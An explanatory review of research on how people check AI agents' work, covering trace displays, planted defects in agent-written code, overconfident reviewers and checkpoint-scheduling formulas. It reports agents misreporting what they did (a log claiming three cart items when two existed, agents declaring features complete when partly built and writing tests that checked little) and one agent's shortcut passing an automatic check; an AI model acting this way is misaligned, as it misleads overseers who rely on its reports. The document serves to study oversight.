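Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of correct runs and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only about 81%. If a different check passed 95% of correct runs but only 30% of wrong ones, a pass would raise the chance to 93%.

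Modern agents rarely do anything absurd, so getting a general impression of the process is close to the first kind of check. In the aquarium task, the agent was right to open the ticket page, look up prices and multiply by four, but one of its inputs was wrong. A box labeled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or invented it.

This also helps explain why the flowchart did poorly and Trace2Flow did better. Trace2Flow's diagrams helped mainly with mistakes that changed the diagram's shape. Drawing the process more clearly may not help much on its own. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged answers about as accurately with a model's raw reasoning (94%) as with two diagrams of it (89% and 94%), although the questions were too easy to show much difference.

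*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines what happens when people have only the process to judge by. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, most of whom could not solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw something different alongside the answers.

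| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. That is slightly too harsh, because seeing the full reasoning led to as many correct judgments as seeing arguments on both sides. But it did so by making people more willing to accept right answers, without making them better at rejecting wrong ones, which is what oversight requires.

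Only the arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a point. The six-point drop could be due to chance in groups of this size. Still, it makes sense that people find more errors when a display includes reasons to doubt the answer. An agent's trace contains few such reasons, since the agent records why it did things and seldom why they might have been mistakes.

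### Requirements and assumptions

The specification view is a more practical way to give people something to test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues divide it into two parts, based on when someone could write each part down.

Requirements can be worked out from the request before the agent starts. If someone asks for the price of a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement is that the agent searched for trains on that Friday. Assumptions are decisions that affect the answer but are hard to predict. When the agent works out the price of a family's museum membership, it may assume that the family won't bring guests.

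In the aquarium example, the requirements would include finding a price for each family member and counting four visits. The assumptions would include that the user lives outside Washington. A user who lives in Seattle would spot the error as soon as she read that assumption, without searching the trace for the step where the agent left a box unticked.

Listing requirements helps because they come from the user's request, so she can check the output against them without relying on the agent's steps. Someone who follows those steps to work out the right answer can easily repeat the agent's mistake, as one of the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study did. Listing assumptions helps because each one implies an alternative, which shows the user that there was a choice.

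Agents can make these choices for reasons unrelated to the user. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have chosen whichever option took the fewest clicks. A user reading the trace might miss either assumption and would have no reason to compare the two.

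### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested an interface that combined these ideas. It kept the full trace and added highlights, a short summary, and lists of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item showed the relevant text and screenshots.

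Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. The outputs came from real runs using GPT-5, and half were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each output and could search the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
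| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence out of 7, all judgments | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence out of 7 when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much the measurements vary, so that readers can compare seconds with ratings. The one used here is Hedges' g:

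g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the old and new interfaces, s is the standard deviation (how widely the results spread), and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. When people missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 1.35 points, so the difference is 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

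Each interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and these ranges are very wide. The new interface might have made people considerably more accurate or somewhat less accurate. The time saved on catching errors looks useful, but its interval includes zero, so there may have been no saving. The rise in misplaced confidence could be anything from negligible to very large. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgments as independent although several came from the same person.

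The averages also show that people caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct outputs that people rejected when they had the ordinary trace. This small study therefore gives no evidence that the new interface helped people find errors.

The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss because people were also more confident with HANSEL, without being clearly more accurate. Both displays make it easier to find evidence that supports the answer, and people may think they have checked enough because checking was easy.

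Participants in the third study often checked the parts they could be certain about, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The green check marks may have made this worse. The lists could reassure people, as the process had. One participant approved an output after deciding that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

The interface might also do better in ordinary use. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out the results. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A list of assumptions could matter more to someone who would otherwise read only the answer, but the study didn't test this.

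Participants also wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes. Such edits would let people use the display to steer the agent as well as check its work.

### When the trace is wrong

A reviewer can also read the trace carefully and still be misled, because parts of it may be false. In the first study, one participant asked Magentic-UI to add garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

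Users can guard against some of these mistakes by distinguishing what software records, such as a screenshot of the cart, the address of a page or the code that ran, from the reasons and summaries that the language model writes. In the notation used earlier, the observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ are usually better evidence than the reasoning rᵢ.

Palod and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Users of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models often see only what appears to be a summary of this reasoning. The text they read may therefore leave out a consideration that affected the answer.

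A checklist doesn't solve this problem if it depends on the same trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their studies' checklists by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. This was a fair simulation of a tool that uses only the trace. A tool that compared each requirement with the web page itself might catch more errors, but it would also make some of its own, and the studies didn't test one.

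### What the agent did not do

Many errors are omissions, and even a perfectly accurate trace records only what the agent did. In the tuna task, most of the wrong answers occurred because the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible.

People find omissions hard to notice even in a short text. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether they saw an error in one example each. They reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Some of these reports must have been guesses, since 16% of people reported an error where there was none. Moral arguments are very different from agent runs, but in both, a missing step leaves no text for the reader to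 object to.

Two of the four wrong outputs in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were of this kind. In one task, the agent had to find the highest-rated film with Isabelle Adjani that was under two hours long and on a particular streaming service. It answered that no film met the criteria, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. In the other, it had to list the members of Apple's board who hadn't held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. It named one person and missed two others.

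The one name the agent gave was correct, and a user could have confirmed it from one web page. But the answer also implied that nobody else qualified, which a user could check only by looking at everyone else on the board. The trace is evidence about the candidates the agent examined, but the error may lie among those it never considered. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." All 12 participants thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.

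A display can make some of these gaps visible. For example, the yellow question mark distinguishes a requirement that the agent couldn't confirm from one that the evidence contradicts. In the aquarium task, it would mark the youth price as not found. One participant in the second study ranked the specification view first for this reason, and felt that the other two views conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

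Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays could also summarize abandoned searches, and that agents could try several approaches to give a range of answers. Participants also wanted to see other possible sources. For the film, the agent could list the titles it considered and why it rejected each one. A user who knew Adjani's work might notice that *Nosferatu* was missing, but someone who didn't would need to compare the list with a complete one from an independent source.

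## How well do people check when nothing looks wrong?

In most experiments on traces, researchers ask people directly whether an answer is correct. In ordinary work, nobody asks them this. When the program runs and the tests pass, the user has to decide for herself whether to look further.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter much. Others realized they had done it only later, when something visibly went wrong. One said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

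### An experiment with planted defects

The researchers then watched 36 people, most of them self-rated intermediate programmers, write short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Each function had to pass an automated test before participants could submit it, but the researchers told them the test covered only basic functionality.

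Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible failure (it failed the automated test, and a comment explained the problem) and one with a silent defect that the test didn't catch. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

This produced 71 usable attempts at a task with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

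### Why a sensible test can miss a defect

In one task, the agent had to work out what each member of a club owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The planted defect treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If A is the sum of a member's approved charges and R is the sum of her refunds, then

correct total = A − R

agent's total = A

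The agent's total is too high by exactly R. A test without a refund therefore can't reveal the defect, however many charges and cancellations it includes. Some invented amounts show the difference:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is thoughtful, because an agent could easily count a cancelled charge by mistake, but it checks for a different error. The third test reveals the defect and is easy to interpret, since a member who got all her money back owes nothing. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code, might not reveal anything.

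Nine of the 12 people who had the refund defect in the billing task fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one. To find it, they had to test a class that started exactly when another ended. They spent longer on this task than others spent on the billing task (8.7 minutes on average, against 6.1) and were nearly as confident. The billing task mentioned refunds by name, which probably made them an obvious thing to test, while people had to think of back-to-back classes for themselves. Because the results differed so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often people would catch other defects.

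An interface could help by comparing the task's requirements with the tests and highlighting any that are untested. For the billing task, it could show that the tests covered charges and cancellations but not refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues propose this but haven't tried it. Highlighting would help less with the timetable unless someone had thought to list back-to-back classes as a separate case.

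### Where the checks stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 attempts to see how far the participant's checking went.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that failed just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 6 relied on the required test alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 checked a different risk |
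| Recognized the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | 4 recognized it but didn't fix it |

Of the 28 attempts in the last row, 26 went through every stage. In the other two, the participants fixed the defect without a targeted test and so skipped some stages.

More than half of the 43 failures came from people who reran an existing example or made some other general check, and hardly any came from people who didn't check at all. One participant said that when the available tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

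A reminder to check would therefore help much less than a suggestion of what to check. If everyone had made some extra check and the later stages had gone as before, the share of defects fixed through the full sequence would have risen from 37% to 40%. If instead the share of checkers who examined a relevant risk had risen from about six in ten to nine in ten, the share of defects fixed would have risen to about 54%. The 54% estimate assumes that people who needed the suggestion would have done as well afterward as those who thought of the risk themselves, which may be too optimistic.

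The five people who ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realize what the result meant needed a different kind of help. An interface could ask the user to enter the answer she expects before she runs a test. If she typed $0 and the program returned $50, the interface could point out the mismatch. This resembles the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, in which people had to think before they saw an AI's answer.

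People fixed 18 of 35 defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized the defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. One participant, surprised to have failed a task in the first round, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round fix rate of 28% is therefore probably a better guide to how people check when they have no reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work, people may not learn for months, if ever, that something they approved was faulty.

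### Confident after missing the defect

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) where they missed the defect or failed to fix it. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Seeing their first-round results did not significantly change their overall confidence.

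They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the others. Longer checking may have helped them find the defects, but they must have spent some of the extra time fixing them. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. That difference may partly reflect their success, since finding a defect is a reason to feel thorough. The ratings were also informative only when the researchers compared them with the same person's other ratings, because people used the scale differently. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but found no reliable sign of a missed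 defect in either.

Programming knowledge made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that frequent use of agents doesn't teach people to check them. The less experienced programmers were about as confident as the others.

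A larger experiment found the same overconfidence. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when the program runs, such as that a total is never negative. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. Assertions are meant to help people catch errors in code, so a programmer who trusts a wrong one may be worse off than with none.

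A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, even when she feels sure. Her colleagues would learn more from a record of what she tested than from a confidence rating. Some of the trace displays discussed earlier also raised people's confidence without clearly making them more accurate.

### The effect of a visible failure

A visible failure gives people a good reason to be suspicious of the agent, so Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether people fixed silent defects that came later in the same round. People fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between.

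This suggests that one success is enough to make people relax again. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only six people contributed to the group of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it about two times in five. If a failure only made people more careful for a short while, their performance should later have fallen back to about that level, not to 1 in 11. Perhaps a success right after a failure is especially reassuring because the problem seems to have gone away. It seems more likely that the very low figure is partly due to chance or to which six people were in the group.

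If the effect does fade this quickly, an interface can't rely on past mistakes to keep users alert. It would do better to base its warnings on the current task. For example, it could warn that nobody has tested a refund, even if the agent's last ten functions were perfect.

### An old problem with automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem among people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. It points out that designers automate a process because a machine runs it better than a person, then ask a person to make sure the machine is running it properly. People don't monitor a system well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The general checks in the coding experiment were often like this, since people did something active that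 told them little about the defect.

Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, and concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A coding agent that leaves a silent defect in its code does not fail obviously. The comparison with plant operators isn't exact, because a programmer can stop and study finished code, while an operator has to watch a process that keeps moving. But both need skills that fade without practice. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

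Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. As agents improve, the people who oversee them will encounter fewer defects to learn from.

### When the agent also writes the tests

Participants in the experiment at least had a test that the agent hadn't written. In practice, agents often write both the program and its tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that such tests are not independent evidence. An agent that misunderstands refunds can write a test with the wrong expected total, and code with the same mistake will pass. The user then has to check the tests as well as the code.

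*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes large projects in which agents declared features complete when they had only partly built them. Some of the agents' tests checked that a program accepted an option but not that the option did anything. In one case every test passed, yet the finished program could at first build little more than a simple C program, and fixing it took about another week. The developers came to rely on evidence that didn't come from the agent, such as tests from the original software, realistic workloads and trying the program by hand.

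An interface should therefore show who wrote each test and keep the agent's own tests separate. Wang and colleagues also suggest matching the evidence to the task. For a program that processes data, the agent could write a short summary that includes how it handled missing values. The sales manager would then see the decision about her blank cell without reading code or tests.

### How experienced developers check

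Researchers can count missed defects in an experiment, but the tasks are artificial. Interviews can show what people do at work, though usually not how many defects they miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, of whom 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day.

Participants oversaw the agent in four ways. Before a task, they set limits for it, such as a list of files it must not delete. They then worked out a plan with it, sometimes writing a piece of the code themselves to show what they wanted. They occasionally glanced at the agent while it ran. Finally, they reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts in these reviews. The table adds ways an interface could make each shortcut safer, although the study didn't test any of them.

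| Shortcut | How it can fail | What an interface could show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may depart from the plan | Where the finished code differs from the plan |
| Taking passed tests as proof | The tests may leave out a requirement | Which requirements each test covers, and who wrote it |
| Skimming the code and the agent's summary | A small change may have large effects | What else in the program each change affects |
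| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The user may not recognize a mistake | Examples she can judge without knowing the code |

The last shortcut is the hardest to make safe. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but someone new to a language may not know what a mistake in it looks like. This fits the low success rate of beginners in the experiment. For important work, the best help may be another person who knows the language.

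Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This check works better when the agents make unrelated mistakes. If each is independently wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But if the prompt doesn't say how to treat refunds, for example, both may make the same assumption, and their agreement is weak evidence that they did what the user wanted.

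Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these partial checks are adaptations to a job that is too large to do completely, "not lazy shortcuts". The developers had limited time and attention, so they settled for a check that was good enough, which is known as satisficing. They also made this safer by giving agents small tasks, many of which took less than a minute. Reading a plan and glancing at the tests may not be good enough after a run of several hours.

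### One fly for the whole group

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a team of biologists and computer scientists at a computational biology laboratory who test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The team designs repeatable tasks, runs the agents, and then examines their outputs and logs rather than watching them continuously. Looking for failures is part of the team's job, so its members are probably more suspicious than most users.

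In one task, an agent had to measure how a light affected the movement of fruit flies. The correct method is to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. For n flies, the effect of the light is

D = (1/n) Σ (onᵢ − offᵢ)

The agent used a single fly, k, to represent the whole group:

D′ = onₖ − offₖ

By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average. The laboratory's automatic check accepted any answer within a set margin, so the agent's answer passed. The lead researcher found the problem only by reviewing the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

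The method matters even when the answer is right, because anyone who reuses the analysis on new flies could get a wrong answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the light changes the speeds of three flies by 2, 6 and 10 millimeters per second. The average is 6, and an agent that uses only the second fly also gets 6, so its program passes a check of the answer. If the third fly's change were 16, the average would be 8, but the program would still report 6.

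The researchers used the accepted margin as a shortcut, which was sensible because nobody can study every run in detail. An interface could support this shortcut by reporting how many different flies contributed to the result. A count of rows might not be enough, because the agent had in effect copied one fly's data to stand in for the others. A similar count would show the sales manager that her total covered three of the four deals.

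In this case, looking at the process revealed a fault that wasn't visible in the output. The trace studies gave less encouraging results, but the biologist had an advantage over many of their participants because he knew the laboratory's rule, to average each fly's data first, and could compare the agent's steps with it.

The team also used a quick visual check. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so lines showing the positions of its two front legs should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the data are wrong. But the check misses some errors. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while the programming language MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate, so the plot looks right. Comparing a few labels with the video would be a more direct test.

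The researchers debated whether describing the whole method in advance could have prevented such errors. A detailed prompt leaves the agent less room to invent its own method, but it requires the user to do much of the thinking first. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, while the detailed prompt cost more to run.

### Who should carry the burden?

Passi and Singh argue that oversight fails when companies treat it as the user's job alone. They say effective oversight has four components: knowing what the agent can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it behaves, and intervening in time when it goes wrong, which depends on the other three. Yet in the systems they observed, developers put more effort into controls such as pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand when to use them.

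Users don't control most of what they need to check an agent's work. The company that builds the agent decides what its interface displays, and the employer decides how much time, training and authority a reviewer gets. An employee who approves a faulty result may take the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

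They ask builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They ask employers to decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or inspect its records, and to count reviewing as part of the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly want employers to teach reviewers to recognize fatigue, to rotate people through the role and to keep reviewers' professional skills in use. Bainbridge also suggested having plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

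The coding experiment somewhat supports this argument. Most participants missed the silent defects even though the researchers had warned them that the automated test was incomplete, so a notice that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers is also a reason for employers to choose reviewers who know the subject.

The evidence for the specific remedies is much weaker. Neither paper tests whether they help people catch more errors. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers and the interview study with Dhanorkar, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate opinions. Part of the burden also has to stay with the user. The builder can display the blank probability and the employer can give the sales manager an hour to review the forecast, but only someone who knows how her company records its deals can decide what the blank means.

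### When a light check is reasonable

Some tasks don't warrant a long review. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Another read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because his colleagues would depend on him to know how it worked. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that writing tests by default creates work that many tasks don't justify.

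As with steering, a check is worth making if it saves more time on average than it takes:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the work contains a defect, d is the chance that the check leads the user to fix it, L is the time she would lose if the defect got through, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose one function in 20 has a defect that would take 20 hours to fix later. The expected loss is then one hour per function. In the coding experiment, people who checked a relevant risk fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts, and the others fixed it in 2 of 31. At those rates, a relevant check would be worth doing if it took less than 39 minutes, and a general one if it took less than about four. If the same defect were in a throwaway demonstration and would take only 20 minutes to fix, even the relevant check would have to take less than 39 seconds to be worth doing.

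These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing a relevant check, because the people who thought of one may already have been better programmers. They still show why stakes matter so much, and why a general check can waste time even when stakes are high.

The same objection applies to the experiment's own results. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more important work would get more attention. People may catch more silent defects when a mistake would have consequences for them. But low stakes don't explain the participants' confidence. Someone who knows they checked lightly should be less sure that the work meets every requirement, but in most of the failed attempts people rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

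The stakes can also rise after the check. A prototype may become part of a product, and a quick estimate may end up in a report to the board. If the interface kept a record of what nobody had tested, the next user would know what to check first.

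## How often should the agent stop for its user?

An early mistake can spoil everything that follows if the agent stops only at the end, but if it stops after every step, checking may take the user longer than doing the task would have. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) said "I'd rather do it myself" when faced with that much checking.

### Acting or asking

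Researchers considered this problem long before AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask her whether she did, or open her calendar and fill in the appointment.

Horvitz compared these options by their expected utility, which is their value to the user averaged over what she might want. For acting, this is

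EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

where u is the value of each outcome. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. An unnecessary question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but someone who wants the appointment would rather have it without a question. The program should therefore do nothing when p is low, ask when it is in the middle and act when it is high.

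An agent usually has to choose between acting and asking. Like any other check, a question is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. If a question takes the sales manager one minute and a wrong guess about the blank cell would waste 20 minutes of her time, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 95% sure. If it is about to email the forecast to the board, and a wrong number would waste two of her working days, it should be about 99.9% sure before sending it without asking.

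In Horvitz's account, these costs depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability that the action is wanted. But Horvitz treats each decision separately. In a long agent run, the value of stopping also depends on how many unchecked steps came before and how much work will build on them.

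### How people check and repair a run

Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to whole runs. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, such as booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually went through the same cycle:

1. Confirmation: the user checks whether the latest result is what she expected.
2. Diagnosis: if it isn't, she goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
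3. Correction: she tells the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 went on to correction. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. One log recorded the agent clicking July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Some agents let users take control at any time, but six people said this still left them unsure when to look.

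### Where to put the checkpoints

The researchers then built a mathematical model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected time to a correct result. It makes four assumptions:

- Each result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so she looks for a mistake by starting at the last step she confirmed.
- After a mistake, everything that follows is wrong too.
- When the user confirms a step, all the earlier steps are right.

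Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i of an N-step task, and the next checkpoint is at step j. The expected time from there to the end is

T[i, j] = cⱼ + P × V(j) + Σ Qₘ × (Dₘ + fₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)), for m = i + 1 to j

The first term, cⱼ, is the time the user takes to confirm step j. P is the chance that every step since i is right, and V(j) is the expected time from step j onward with the best choice of later checkpoints.

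The sum covers the cases where something went wrong. Qₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. If pₖ is the chance that the agent gets step k right, then

P = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ

Qₘ = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

Dₘ is the time the user takes to inspect steps i + 1 to m, fₘ is the time she takes to explain the correction, and Rₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. She now knows that the steps before m are right, so the calculation continues from step m − 1.

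The software uses dynamic programming to find the best schedule. It works backward from the final step, where there is always a check. For each earlier step, it calculates T for every possible next checkpoint and keeps the one with the lowest T. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the software recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, using a simulated agent so that they could control its speed and mistakes. The baseline was a single confirmation at the end, which they considered standard for agents at the time. Each person did three kinds of task both ways, with the mistake in the same part of the run each time.

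| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 16% |

Intermediate checkpoints reduced average completion time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them and seven preferred a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

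These results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary use. Every trial in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would contain none. In those runs, the extra checkpoints only take time. Participants also did one run without a mistake, but there was no matching run to compare it with.

The time saved was also mostly waiting time. Waiting for the agent took 78% of the average trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. With checkpoints, people spent less time on diagnosis but more on confirmation, so they may not have done less work. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain little from a shorter wait, and the checkpoints would interrupt her. If she was in a meeting when the agent reached a checkpoint, the agent would have to wait, and the model doesn't include that delay.

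The researchers compared the schedule with some other ways of placing checkpoints, but only in simulation. They placed varying numbers of checkpoints at random and ran each version 5,000 times. Completion time was long with very few or very many checkpoints and shortest in between. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which suggests that the number of checkpoints matters more than their exact positions.

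### A 30-step example

To show how checkpoint spacing should change as agents improve, the table applies the researchers' formula to a 30-step task with evenly spaced checkpoints that stay in place after a mistake. It uses times from one of their simulations of image editing: 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect each step during diagnosis and 10 seconds to redo each step. It leaves out the agent's first attempt (300 seconds) and the time to explain corrections, because these are the same on average for every schedule.

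| When the agent stops | Extra time with 5% errors per step | Extra time with 0.5% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 336 seconds | 303 seconds |
| Every 5 steps | 136 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Every 6 steps | 136 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Every 10 steps | 155 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Every 15 steps | 192 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Only at the end | 318 seconds | 42 seconds |

With an error rate of 5%, stopping every five or six steps is best, and the shortest and longest intervals both take more than twice as long. With an error rate of 0.5%, the best interval in the table is 15 steps.

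An approximation shows why. Let k be the number of steps between checks, e the error rate per step, and c, d and r the times to confirm, inspect a step and redo a step. The extra time per step is roughly

c/k + e(d + r)(k + 1)/2

The first part is the cost of confirming, which the user spreads over more steps as k grows. The second part is the expected cost of a mistake, since on average she inspects about half the interval and the agent redoes about half. The total is lowest when

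k ≈ √(2c / (e(d + r)))

This gives a best interval of about 5.5 steps for the weaker agent and 17.5 for the better one. Because of the square root, cutting mistakes to one-tenth only roughly triples the interval.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a similar rule for software that discards all work since the last check when it finds an error. If a check uses as many resources as a step, the rule gives intervals of about 4 and 14 steps. They tested it with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems, using a checking program that never made mistakes. They tried three levels of resource use per check, and for each one the rule correctly predicted which tested interval would use the fewest resources overall.

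For the better agent, checking at the best interval saves less than five seconds over checking only at the end, so on a task of this length there is little reason to stop just to save time. But people also give better agents longer tasks. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 steps without a mistake, about the same as the weaker agent's chance over 30 steps.

### When the user misses a mistake

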